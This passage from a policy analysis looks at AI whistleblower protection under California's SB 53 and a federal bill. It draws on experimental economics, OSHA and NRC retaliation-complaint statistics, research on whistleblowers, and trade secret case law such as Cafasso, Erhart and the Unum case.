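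Most prosecutors kept investigating, perhaps partly out of concern for the victim, who gets back 20 points when an investigation finds misconduct. If a prosecutor values each of those points at a fraction *a* of one of their own, the precision needed to make investigating worthwhile falls from two thirds to 20 / (30 + 20*a*). That is 50% if they value the victim's points half as much as their own, and 40% if they value them equally. At a precision of 58%, investigating is worthwhile for any prosecutor whose *a* is above 0.22.

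After the main game, Mechtenberg and colleagues tested this explanation by asking subjects to divide 100 points between themselves and a stranger. Under protection on reporting, prosecutors who offered half were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept everything.

The size of the drop depends partly on the payoffs the researchers chose. Precision fell from just above the bar to just below it, and the average gain from investigating changed by only about four points. If an investigation had cost 10 points instead of 20, the bar would have been one third, and even a selfish prosecutor would have investigated every report under both rules. A regulator who weighs a report of possible mass deaths against a few weeks of staff time should have a much lower bar than two thirds.

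False reports can't be the whole explanation either. The rates in the first table imply that about 54% of reports were true when protection required an investigation and about 75% when it required proof, but prosecutors investigated 79% of reports under both rules. When protection required proof, reports were at least as reliable as they had been without any protection, yet prosecutors investigated a smaller share of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues infer that prosecutors doubt reports more once a protection scheme exists. If officials react the same way to AI whistleblower laws, honest engineers could lose credibility because the law gives them something to gain, even if few of their colleagues lie.

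### Why misconduct did not fall

More employees reported misconduct under easy protection, but prosecutors ignored more of the reports and investigated less of the misconduct overall. Multiplying the average reporting and investigation rates gives the share of misconduct they investigated, which was roughly 71% without protection and 61% with it.

Employers had little reason to behave better. Leaving aside any effect on dismissals, an employer who gains 50 points from misconduct and risks a fine of 60 comes out ahead unless the chance of an investigation is above five in six, and it was lower than that under both rules. Mechtenberg and colleagues used the actual play to calculate employers' average gain from breaking the law. With protection, the gain rose from 4.32 to 7.66 points when the employee was weak and from 7.37 to 13.18 when the employee was strong.

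Misconduct by employers with weak employees barely changed, going from 38% to 39%. Among employers with strong employees, it rose from 42% to 56%, where the model had predicted a decrease, but the rise was not statistically significant. The researchers say that misconduct was more common where employers gained more from it. That holds for the cases with the largest and smallest gains, but the two middle cases, whose gains were nearly equal, are in the reverse order.

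In the final article, *Whistleblower protection*, published in the *European Economic Review*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) reached the same conclusion about deterrence. They reported that protection increased the reporting of misconduct but that the predicted gains in detection and deterrence "do not materialize". In their summary, they attributed this mainly to prosecutors' reluctance to investigate. They had also blamed false reports for that reluctance in the 2018 summary, but the 2020 summary does not mention false reports.

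### Requiring proof before protection

Requiring proof nearly eliminated the incentive to lie. The rate of false reports fell to 19% among weak employees and 5% among strong ones, slightly below the rates without any protection. The rates of true reports stayed high, at 92% and 80%, and were slightly lower than under easy protection, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The effect on misconduct was more modest. Only 20% of employers with weak employees broke the law, about half the rate under easy protection. But the improvement over no protection was not statistically significant for employers with either kind of employee. Prosecutors investigated about 68% of misconduct, no more than without protection, so better detection does not explain the improvement. In the model, employers had a reason to obey the law because those who did could always dismiss a weak employee,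 while those who broke it and were caught had to keep the employee and lost 40 points as a result. AI companies would have the same incentive only if their misconduct were as easy to prove.

In the version where investigations missed 30% of misconduct, an employee who reported truthfully had only about an even chance of protection, because protection required the prosecutor both to investigate and to find the evidence. True reports fell to 86% and 76%, again not a statistically significant decline. Misconduct rose from 20% to 32% among employers with weak employees and from 46% to 65% among those with strong ones. The second increase was statistically significant, and the first narrowly missed the usual threshold.

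The game probably understates how many honest people a proof requirement would deter from reporting. A weak employee in the game was going to lose the job anyway, so a true report that failed left the employee no worse off. Even a strong employee who reported without protection faced only a 30% chance of dismissal, and then started the next round with a new employer. An AI engineer, by contrast, could lose a career over a warning that investigators fail to confirm.

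The researchers warn against treating the proof requirement as a policy recommendation. In the game, an investigation reveals the truth immediately, whereas a real employee may wait years. They cite Brigitte Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who correctly reported her employer's misconduct and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

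Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, wrote that stricter requirements "lead to better outcomes" for reporting and deterrence, and presented this as a reason to doubt international recommendations for easy protection. They called the false reports "fraudulent", but by 2018 they had changed the word to "non-meritorious" and described the proof rule as a benchmark. Anyone who cites this experiment in favour of a proof requirement is relying on a position the researchers have since softened.

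A proof requirement would work even less well for AI dangers than for fraud. An investigator can establish that a company falsified its accounts, but may find nothing that confirms a warning about the probability of harm.

### From the laboratory to an AI company

The easy-protection rule was much looser than SB 53, which requires reasonable cause. Employees in the game got protection by pressing a button, and every report looked equally reasonable to the prosecutor. The 81% is therefore the rate of false reporting when the law filters out no reports. How much a real court would filter out depends on the kind of claim, because an invented test result is easier to expose than an exaggerated probability.

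Employers in the game also had no same-action defence, so protection was absolute. A false report was therefore worth more to the students than it would be to an engineer with a documented record of poor work.

The students faced no penalty for lying. They were anonymous and met new partners every round, so nobody could get a reputation for false alarms. They also did not have to state a falsehood, because the instructions described a report as asking the prosecutor to investigate. The researchers tested whether people would hold back if a false report hurt the employer, but taking 10 points from the employer for every investigation made no significant difference. They did not test consequences for the person lying, which real whistleblowers can face. In Germany, an employee who knowingly makes an untrue report can be liable for the damage, as Bigus and Momsen explain in *Whistleblowing*.

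Half the employees in the game were weak, and their employers were almost certain to dismiss them. Few companies have so many employees facing dismissal. If only one employee in twenty had been weak and everyone else had behaved as in the experiment, about 73% of reports under easy protection would have been true, enough to justify investigating them. But employers in the game broke the law in nearly half of all rounds. If real misconduct is rarer, a larger share of reports will be false.

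The stakes were small, with keeping a job worth €2.67 in a round that counted for payment. A real salary is a stronger reason to lie, but an engineer caught lying also has far more to lose, so it isn't obvious whether higher stakes would lead to more false reports or fewer.

The game also left out a possible benefit of unfounded reports. *Do Meritless Whistleblower Claims Hurt Companies and Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), an article on Sarbanes-Oxley cases, suggests that even a meritless claim may deter manipulation by leading auditors and directors to monitor a company more closely. An investigation in the game had no such effect on later rounds. A false alarm about a model's safeguards might likewise lead a company to test them again.

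A later experiment in Hamburg suggests that easy protection can deter misconduct if investigators respond to every report. Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, had 147 students play a similar game in which a report automatically triggered an investigation. When reporting also protected employees from losing money to their managers, false reports rose from 13% to 31%, but embezzlement by managers fell from 41% to 24%. When employees could also report anonymously, false reports rose to 54% and embezzlement fell to 8%. However, investigations in this game took none of the authority's time or money, so large numbers of false reports could not slow the authority down.

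## How retaliation complaints end under other safety statutes

Unlike the Hamburg researchers, officials who handle real retaliation complaints seldom know which reports were false, and their statistics record only how each complaint ended. The federal AI bill would send complaints to the Labor Department. The department already handles retaliation complaints under aviation, nuclear power, railroad and corporate fraud laws, so its record under those laws is the closest guide available.

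### Outcomes at the Labor Department

OSHA's most recent outcomes by statute are for fiscal year 2023, which ended in September 2023. The table covers AIR21, the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) for nuclear workers, the Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA) and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). "Merit" means OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated. "Moved to court" counts workers who took their case to federal court because the Department of Labor had not decided it in time, as Trevor Murray did with his complaint against UBS.

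| Statute | Completed | Merit | Settled | Dismissed | Moved to court | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 (aviation) | 66 | 2 (3%) | 9 (14%) | 43 (65%) | 0 | 12 (18%) |
| ERA (nuclear) | 16 | 0 | 2 (13%) | 11 (69%) | 0 | 3 (19%) |
| FRSA (rail) | 177 | 1 (1%) | 31 (18%) | 110 (62%) | 15 (8%) | 20 (11%) |
| SOX (corporate fraud) | 114 | 2 (2%) | 17 (15%) | 73 (64%) | 12 (11%) | 10 (9%) |
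| All statutes OSHA enforces | 3,649 | 23 (1%) | 868 (24%) | 2,154 (59%) | 42 (1%) | 562 (15%) |

Sixteen nuclear cases are too few to support a percentage. Adding up the six years from 2018 to 2023 gives steadier figures, in per cent of all outcomes:

| Statute | Outcomes | Merit | Settled | Dismissed | Moved to court | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 | 484 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 68.2 | 0 | 12.4 |
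| ERA | 159 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 10.7 |
| FRSA | 1,318 | 1.5 | 12.7 | 67.9 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| SOX | 803 | 1.1 | 19.4 | 58.0 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| All statutes | 19,003 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 56.9 | 1.7 | 16.3 |

Under the four laws together, OSHA decided 1,826 complaints in those six years and found merit in 44 of them, or 2.4%. Another 448 ended in a settlement, so workers who got anything at this first stage got it from a settlement about ten times as often as from a merit finding. A worker who loses at OSHA can ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge, but these tables don't include the judges' decisions.

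Few nuclear and aviation workers file retaliation complaints with OSHA. In fiscal 2023 OSHA received 13 nuclear complaints and 64 aviation complaints, though the numbers used to be higher. OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21* lists 47 completed nuclear cases and 109 completed aviation cases for 2017. The nuclear power industry directly employs about 100,000 people, and OSHA dismissed complaints from 11 nuclear workers in 2023. Even if all 11 had invented their complaints, this kind of misuse would be rare.

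Only totals are available for 2025. OSHA received 14,125 complaints under all its statutes and docketed (opened a case for) 3,352. It expects the number of complaints to fall by about 3% in 2026 because a new online form now redirects people whose complaints belong with another agency.

### What a dismissal can mean

OSHA's tables list all dismissals in one column, without reasons. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, describes the steps at which a complaint can fail. An investigator first checks that the complaint meets the minimum legal requirements. The employer then submits its account, and the worker can answer it. The investigator may interview witnesses, reads the documents and writes up the evidence. If the evidence does not give reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, OSHA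 dismisses the complaint.

Some complaints fail at the start because the worker filed too late. AIR21 allows 90 days, which is short for someone who has just lost a job and doesn't know the law exists. Other complaints fail because the statute doesn't cover the employer or doesn't protect the kind of report the worker made. An AI whistleblower law would likewise not protect an engineer who reported a danger outside its definition, even if the danger was real.

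Many more complaints probably fail on causation. The worker raised a concern and the employer dismissed her, but she can't show that the concern led to the dismissal. She may be wrong about her employer's reasons, or she may be right but have no access to the emails that would prove it.

A complaint can also fail because it is too vague. GAO (2016), the watchdog agency of Congress, found that officials had dismissed one for this reason under the Energy Department's separate programme for contractors' employees. The worker appealed with more specific information, but the department treated it as a recharacterisation of events and denied the appeal.

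OSHA also has few investigators. Ogletree Deakins, another employers' law firm, counted 76 at the end of 2018, down from 100 in 2014. Decisions took an average of 272 days in 2018, against a target of 90. Total whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, though special teams cut the average age of pending cases to 151 days. OSHA told Congress that its duties under the other statutes had lengthened processing times and weakened its investigations of workplace safety complaints. It wants to transfer those statutes, along with 38 staff, to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would presumably also handle the AI complaints if Congress passed the bill. An overloaded investigator may miss a witness who would have confirmed the worker's account, but the tables don't show how often that happens.

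And some workers invent their claims. Their dismissals go into the same column as all the others.

### The nuclear regulator's own record

Nuclear workers can also complain to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The NRC can't give anyone a job back, but it can penalise the employer. It calls retaliation "discrimination".

In 2024, 41% of discrimination concerns at reactors met the NRC's first legal test, up from 39% in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. A worker meets this test by giving facts that support a reasonable inference on the same four points an aviation worker has to prove.

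By 30 April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns raised in 2024, but only 26% of those that warranted investigation had closed. In 83% of the closed cases, the worker had withdrawn the concern. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 23 concerns from 2024 that warranted investigation, two of them at fuel facilities. The percentages would fit six closed cases out of 23, five of them withdrawn, which would leave only one closed for any other reason.

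The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2023* described the same situation a year earlier. By April 2024, no cases had been substantiated and most were still open. An investigation can take up to a year, so a count made each April will miss most of the previous year's results.

Completed investigations are better evidence. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2020* covers 159 discrimination investigations that the office opened and closed between 2015 and 2019. The office substantiated five of them, or 3%, compared with about half of its falsification cases. One likely reason is that investigators have to infer a manager's motive, while a falsified record is itself evidence. In fiscal 2020 the office substantiated three of 23 discrimination cases, or 13%. Two of the three concerned the Tennessee Valley Authority, which received a civil penalty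 of $606,942. Without those two cases the rate would have been about 5%, so a single employer can substantially change the annual rate.

The NRC's Office of Investigations closed 25 discrimination investigations in fiscal 2025, according to its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The office has stopped publishing how many investigations it substantiated, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

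### Critics and advocates on the same figures

A critic of the AI laws could take these outcomes as evidence that most complaints are worthless. Investigators who can question both sides find merit in about one case in forty, and the pattern is old. *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013), a report in the trade magazine ISHN, had a headline saying that most are dismissed or withdrawn. In fiscal 2012, OSHA dismissed 1,665 complaints, workers withdrew 565, and 405 ended in settlements. The critic could add that employers settle some weak claims just to get rid of them.

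Advocates blame the agencies. The Better Government Association, an Illinois watchdog group, counted 687 retaliation complaints from nuclear plant workers to the NRC between 2010 and 2016 in its investigation *'Nobody Really Cares'*. The NRC investigated about a third of them and upheld none. An NRC spokeswoman replied that the threshold for accepting an allegation is "very low", that the burden of proof is far higher, and that more than a quarter of the cases had settled privately before any investigation.

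One of the 687 came from Marilyn Lingle, who measured radiation on scrap metal at a plant that a contractor was dismantling near Chicago. She worked slowly and followed procedure. Her bosses began to fault her performance, and they reprimanded and suspended her. On paper, she now looked like the weak employee with a grievance whom critics worry about. She died before the NRC's investigation ended. The investigators concluded that managers had "greatly exaggerated" the accusations against her and that her complaint was valid. The NRC rejected the investigators' findings after a review with its lawyers, so her case counts among those it did not uphold.

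Chris Mikusko, a security worker at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, complained to the Labor Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after the company laid him off in 2013. The Labor Department ordered the company to give him his job back, but the NRC found his claim unsubstantiated. Either at least one agency was wrong about what happened, or their tests differed so much that the NRC's finding is weak evidence about whether he was telling the truth.

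The Saint Lucie plant in Florida gives the advocates' reading some further support. NRC staff closed every discrimination concern raised there in 2024 without substantiating any. But after interviewing about 75 people in the operations department, an NRC team concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. That finding makes it hard to assume that the workers had invented the problem, though it does not prove that any individual complaint was sound.

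Neither side can calculate a rate of abuse from these numbers. In one hypothetical industry with 100 retaliation complaints, employers retaliated in 60 cases, 38 workers honestly misread their employer's reasons and 2 lied. In another with 100 complaints, 20 were sound, 40 were honest mistakes and 40 were lies. If proof is hard to obtain, both industries could end up with AIR21's results: 3 findings of merit, 17 settlements, 68 dismissals and 12 withdrawals. Most of the dismissed workers could be genuine victims in the first industry and liars in the second.

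The figures also leave out the misuse that critics fear most. When a worker files a report to protect herself and it works, her manager leaves her alone, so she has no reason to file a retaliation complaint.

### Whether whistleblowers are weak performers

Research on which employees report wrongdoing also helps test the critics' worry. The American management scholars Marcia Miceli and Janet Near did much of the early work, using surveys of thousands of federal employees. *Individual and Situational Correlates of Whistle-Blowing* (1988) compared employees who reported what they believed was wrongdoing with those who saw it and kept quiet. The reporters were more likely to hold professional jobs, have long service, feel positive about their work and have recently been recognized for good performance.

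Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled this kind of research in *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), a meta-analysis of 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They too found that people who had blown the whistle tended to be good performers, have more education and hold more senior positions. But personal traits predicted intentions to report better than actual reporting, so performance is a weak guide to who will report.

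This is reasonable evidence against the idea that whistleblowers are mostly poor performers seeking protection from dismissal. It is weaker evidence against the critics' worry, which would be justified even if only a minority did this. A few employees who report when they are about to be fired would barely change a correlation among thousands. Much of the data is also self-reported, and people who expect to be fired may not mention it in a survey.

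Miceli and Near's study predates the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which strengthened federal employees' rights, so it describes who reports when reporting is risky. A stronger law might attract a different mix of people from the one the early surveys found. In the Hamburg experiment, protection that was easy to get drew many more false reports from weak employees.

Whistleblowers' later careers offer an indirect check on whether they were poor performers, since a poor performer should have trouble finding an equally good job. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) followed people who had sued under the False Claims Act. Under that law, private citizens can sue companies for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The study started from more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 and traced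 up to 1,168 employee whistleblowers through court files and public records.

Profiles on a professional networking site provided career histories for 89 of the whistleblowers. On average, they found new work within about a year. The next job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. In their most recent job, on average eight years after the lawsuit, 58% held an equal or better position. These whistleblowers appear to have remained employable. However, they are a small part of the sample, and someone whose career has collapsed is less likely to keep a public profile.

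Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with co-workers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower (about $5,500 to $6,500). Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss. They did not measure how well anyone had worked before reporting, and a drop in income could reflect retaliation, a damaged reputation or weaker ability.

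The study's more direct evidence on misuse comes from three appeals-court rulings that raised what whistleblowers could expect to gain in some parts of the country but not in others. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department's investigations there became 36.5% longer, the department joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements. This suggests that the extra lawsuits were not mostly worthless, since the department should have dropped worthless ones quickly.

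That is encouraging, but a False Claims Act reward is more like the proof rule in the Hamburg game than like SB 53. A whistleblower gets a reward only if the government recovers money, so a baseless lawsuit usually earns nothing. But SB 53 protects a reasonable report even if nobody confirms it.

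## When a safety disclosure carries trade secrets

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a file of test results showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The file also explains how the company trained the model, which is information its rivals would pay for. She could give the file in confidence to a regulator, send it to a newspaper, or take it to a competitor that has offered her a job. Critics worry that a law written to protect the disclosure to the regulator would also protect the other two.

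SB 53 and the U.S. Senate bill protect only reports to officials or people inside the company, so neither would protect an employee who disclosed trade secrets to the public. But the Senate bill includes every member of Congress among the officials who can receive reports. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a member could reveal a trade secret in a speech and the company could not sue the member for it.

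The engineer also risks being sued. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) stops a developer from enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so the company couldn't use her confidentiality agreement against her for making one. But the act's whistleblower rules don't mention claims under trade secret law. A court might or might not treat such a claim as retaliation, which SB 53 forbids. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act", so if the engineer broke trade secret law by handing over the file, the company could argue that the bill doesn't protect her.

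### Immunity from trade secret claims

Criminal law already treats the engineer's choices differently. Under Title 18 of the US Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), a person who steals a trade secret can go to prison for up to ten years, but only if she means to benefit someone other than the owner economically and intends or knows that the theft will harm the owner. That covers taking the file to a competitor but not giving it to a regulator, and a prosecutor would struggle to apply it to most leaks to the press. A company can still bring a civil claim without proving any such intention.

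The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an immunity from criminal and civil liability for people who report in confidence (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)).

To qualify, the engineer must disclose the secret in confidence to a lawyer or, "directly or indirectly", to a federal, state or local official. She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it from the public. If she sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation of law, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is under seal.

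Her disclosure to the official or lawyer must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A suspicion is enough, so she keeps the immunity even if she is wrong. The word "solely" could cause trouble for someone who reports to protect herself. If an engineer reports a real violation mainly to avoid dismissal, the better reading seems to be that she meets the requirement, because she is still using the secret only to report the violation. But her employer could argue that her real purpose was to keep her job.

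The immunity applies only to trade secret law, so a company can still try to sue for breach of contract or misuse of its computers. It covers the engineer's disclosure of the file but not how she got it, so sending the contents to a regulator would not excuse breaking into a colleague's locked folder to get them.

The immunity also covers contractors, so an outside tester might be safe from a trade secret claim but have no protection under SB 53 against losing the contract. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they leave it out, they can't recover legal fees or exemplary (punitive) damages from a worker they failed to notify.

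The largest gap concerns dangers that break no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, AI employees can disclose trade secrets only if the information concerns a violation of law, and only in confidence to the government, perhaps through a lawyer. An engineer who reported a lawful but catastrophic danger might therefore keep her job under SB 53 and still face a trade secret claim.

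SB 53 has narrowed this gap by creating new violations to report. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and it forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that can help with biological weapons until the model's safeguards pass a test, then releases one before they do. That now breaks California law, so the immunity should cover an engineer who reports it in confidence. She would still be exposed if the framework didn't address the danger, or if the model was dangerous even though the company kept every promise.

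The federal bill, as introduced, would not close the rest of the gap. It only protects people who report a company's failure to respond to a serious danger, and doesn't forbid the failure itself. A lawyer might still argue that the failure is a violation of law because the bill calls it an "AI violation". Congress could remove the doubt by extending the 2016 immunity to every report the bill protects.

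| What the engineer does | SB 53 protects her from retaliation | Federal bill would protect her | Immunity from trade secret claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a regulator in confidence about a suspected violation | Yes, if it is a violation of SB 53 | Yes, if it is a federal violation related to AI | Yes |
| Tells a regulator in confidence about a danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Probably, if her act was "lawful" | Doubtful |
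| Tells a newspaper | No | No | No |
| Takes files to a competitor | No | No | No, and it may be a crime |

The table assumes that she is a covered employee and has reasonable grounds for her report.

### Why not protect every disclosure

The Institute for Law & AI favours stronger whistleblower laws but argues against protecting everything an employee discloses about a frontier model. If the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's model weights and algorithms by hiring one person who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, since competitors would soon have the results. The institute also sees a risk to the public, because an employee who published details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce it.

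The argument about hiring is sound, but it applies to a much broader law than SB 53 or the federal bill, since neither would protect a disclosure to a rival. A dishonest engineer could still use a protected report as cover for taking secrets. She might send a file to the Attorney General, keep a second copy, and take it to a job at a competitor. The law would protect only the report to the Attorney General, but the company might never learn about the second copy. If it noticed the download, she could say she copied the file for the report. How well the law protects secrets therefore depends partly on which files an employee may copy to make a report.

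Even an accurate, well-meant disclosure can put the public at risk. If a newspaper printed an account of how a model's safeguards fail, someone could use it to get past them.

### How much an employee may take

Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, General Dynamics C4 Systems, of defrauding the government and copied nearly 11 gigabytes of the company's files, or tens of thousands of pages. She looked only at file names, and testified that when something seemed worth investigating, "I just grabbed the whole folder". Her copies included trade secrets belonging to General Dynamics and other contractors, confidential messages with lawyers, and a patent application that the Patent Office had placed under a secrecy order.

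General Dynamics C4 Systems sued Cafasso for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and she asked the courts to recognise an exception for whistleblowers. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found "some merit" in the idea but did not adopt it. It said that anyone relying on such an exception would have to show why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue a claim. Cafasso had not done so, and her contact with government investigators did not excuse taking so much. The court also upheld an order that she pay the company's legal fees on the contract claim, though it acknowledged that such orders might deter other whistleblowers.

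The case of Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, was less one-sided. He believed the bank had withheld information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and he contacted the agency in January 2015. He later gave documents to the bank's main regulator. He also emailed bank files to his personal account, printed customers' account information and copied files to a USB drive. He sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers. He said he did this for safekeeping because he feared the bank would destroy the evidence.

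Erhart sued the bank for retaliation. The New York Times reported the lawsuit the next day, and shares in the bank's parent company fell 30%. Within days the bank sued him for claims including breach of contract, fraud and computer misuse.

In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of California weighed the bank's interest in its confidentiality agreement against the public's interest in whistleblowing. The court would refuse to enforce the agreement only where the public interest clearly outweighed the bank's, and it considered each use of the information separately. It found the agreement unenforceable for Erhart's reports to the government, partly because an SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the agency about possible violations.

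The court noted that other judges had disagreed about whether whistleblowers could take files as Erhart did. One had refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents" just because the documents might support a complaint. Another had found nothing wrong when whistleblowers took only documents relevant to the alleged fraud. According to JD Supra, the court let Erhart try to show that what he removed was reasonably necessary to support his allegations. Courthouse News reported that the court applied the same test to the bank's confidential information in his own lawsuit.

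Erhart partly fits the critics' picture of an employee who reports to protect himself. Around the time he first contacted the SEC, he believed his job was at risk, and the bank had recently downgraded his performance rating. He said the bank had criticised him for putting audit findings in writing. The test of reasonable necessity depends on whether he needed the documents, so a court doesn't have to decide whether his work was poor or the bank was persecuting him.

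Courts take a long time to apply the test, though. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding Inc* (2020), the US District Court for the Southern District of California ruled five years after Erhart went to the regulators, and it granted only part of each side's request for judgment without a trial.

The 2016 immunity was supposed to spare whistleblowers this kind of litigation. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, was among the first to invoke it. In September 2016, Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Video later showed him carrying boxes of documents out of the office after hours, according to Orrick's *DTSA Immunity* (2017), a law firm's account of the case. He gave the documents to his lawyer and refused to return them. Unum sued, and Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade secret claims, arguing that he was immune.

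The judge refused on 6 December 2016 and granted Unum an injunction, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, quotes the judge's reasoning in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The judge could not tell which documents Loftus had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. Loftus and his lawyer had to give the documents to the court, destroy their copies and get the court's permission before showing them to anyone else.

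Menell argues that the judge turned an immunity into an ordinary defence, which the employee has to prove at his own expense. He thinks an employee who swears that he shared documents only to investigate a suspected violation should be free of the lawsuit unless the company produces concrete evidence against him. Menell also objects that the order seemed to stop Loftus from going to the government.

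Menell is clearly right on that last point, because the statute expressly protects confidential disclosures to officials. The refusal to dismiss the case is easier to defend. The immunity depends on the employee's purpose, and the judge had little besides Loftus's own account of it. But if a company can force a whistleblower into a long lawsuit merely by questioning his motives, the immunity will do little to protect anyone who can't afford a lawyer. A judge could protect both sides by keeping the documents at the court and letting officials read them.

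The case closed in February 2017. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a more successful claim of immunity, in Pennsylvania in March 2018. The court held that a dismissed manager was immune for giving her former employer's secrets to her lawyer. Her case was easier than Loftus's because she had made the disclosure under a court order.

An AI engineer would be safest copying only files she had permission to open, had read, and needed in order to explain the danger, and giving them only to a regulator or her lawyer. A log of the biological weapons tests would probably meet these conditions, but the model's weights almost certainly would not, since a regulator could ask the company for access to the model instead. File size is a poor guide. Cafasso's 11 gigabytes suggested carelessness, but records of a long series of AI tests could take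 up as much space and all be relevant. A much smaller file of training code could be worth far more to a competitor.

SB 53 is unclear on whether an employee may copy documents. It bars contracts that prevent her from disclosing information to the listed recipients, but a company could argue that she can still describe documents she is banned from removing. A California judge would then probably have to ask, as in Erhart's case, whether she needed the documents.

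### Going to the press

Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides audited computer controls at Boeing. In 2007 they complained to managers that auditors were under pressure to approve the controls, and that outside contractors were helping to both design and audit them. A reporter for a Seattle newspaper contacted them, and Neumann described the pressure to her. Tides sent her internal emails and documents after receiving a performance review he considered unjustified. The newspaper published its article in July, and Boeing traced the leaks and fired both men.

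The auditors sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and lost. In *Tides v. The Boeing Co*, Judge Silverman (2011) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the section they relied on protects reports to federal regulators and law enforcement, to Congress, and to supervisors or others in the company who can investigate. The auditors had argued that information in a newspaper article might eventually reach Congress. Silverman answered that, under that reasoning, the act would protect virtually any disclosure to anyone. He contrasted the act with the law for federal employees, which protects "any disclosure" of certain wrongdoing and which courts have applied to disclosures to the press.

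The federal AI bill's list of recipients closely follows the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, so courts would probably read it the same way. An engineer who leaks to the press could also lose the protection of her earlier reports. If she warned her manager, then the Attorney General and then a journalist, the company could try to prove that it would have dismissed her for the leak alone.

Some advocates want to protect public warnings made as a last resort. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's comments on an early draft of the bill, recommended protecting employees who went public because officials had mishandled a report, the danger was urgent, or someone might destroy the evidence. The group would have accepted some loss of trade secrets if the scale of the risk justified it. It pointed to similar provisions in the European Union's whistleblower directive.

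The proposal addresses a real problem, since an engineer whose regulator ignores her has nowhere else to go. But it would leave her to judge whether the danger justified the leak, and nobody could undo the leak if she were wrong. A narrower rule could protect her if she said publicly that she had reported a serious danger and that officials had not acted, but not if she released technical details.

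The recipient in the October dispute at OpenAI was METR, an outside evaluator. METR is not a government body or a law firm, so the 2016 immunity would not cover secrets passed to it unless the person was using it to reach an official indirectly. If OpenAI had authorised the researcher Tomek Korbak to share the information as part of his job, he wouldn't need immunity, so a court would have to know exactly what he was allowed to share.

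Companies can also use confidentiality to suppress criticism that contains no secrets. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the agreements OpenAI pressed on departing staff in 2024 would have barred them from criticising the company even using public facts. Employees' lawyers complained to the SEC that the agreements violated its rules. Those rules cover reports of securities violations, so they would not help someone whose only concern was a dangerous model.

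### Whether a government office can keep the secrets

Supporters of AI whistleblower laws answer the trade secret objection by proposing a secure government office to receive reports. In *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, their advice to California's expert working group, Bullock and Arnold (2025) wrote that such an office would minimise the risk of valuable secrets reaching competitors. The Institute for Law & AI adds that legislators could protect only reports made to that office. It suggested an agency with experience of sensitive AI information, such as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting reports from AI developers. Menell similarly defends the 2016 immunity by pointing out that officials and lawyers are legally required to keep what they learn confidential.

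Having employees report to a government office is a good answer to the fear of poaching, because a competitor gains nothing from a report that stays there. An employee who has a safe place to report also has less excuse for sending files elsewhere. The remaining risk is that an official might leak the report or hackers might steal it. The government can punish an official who leaks, but that doesn't make the information secret again.

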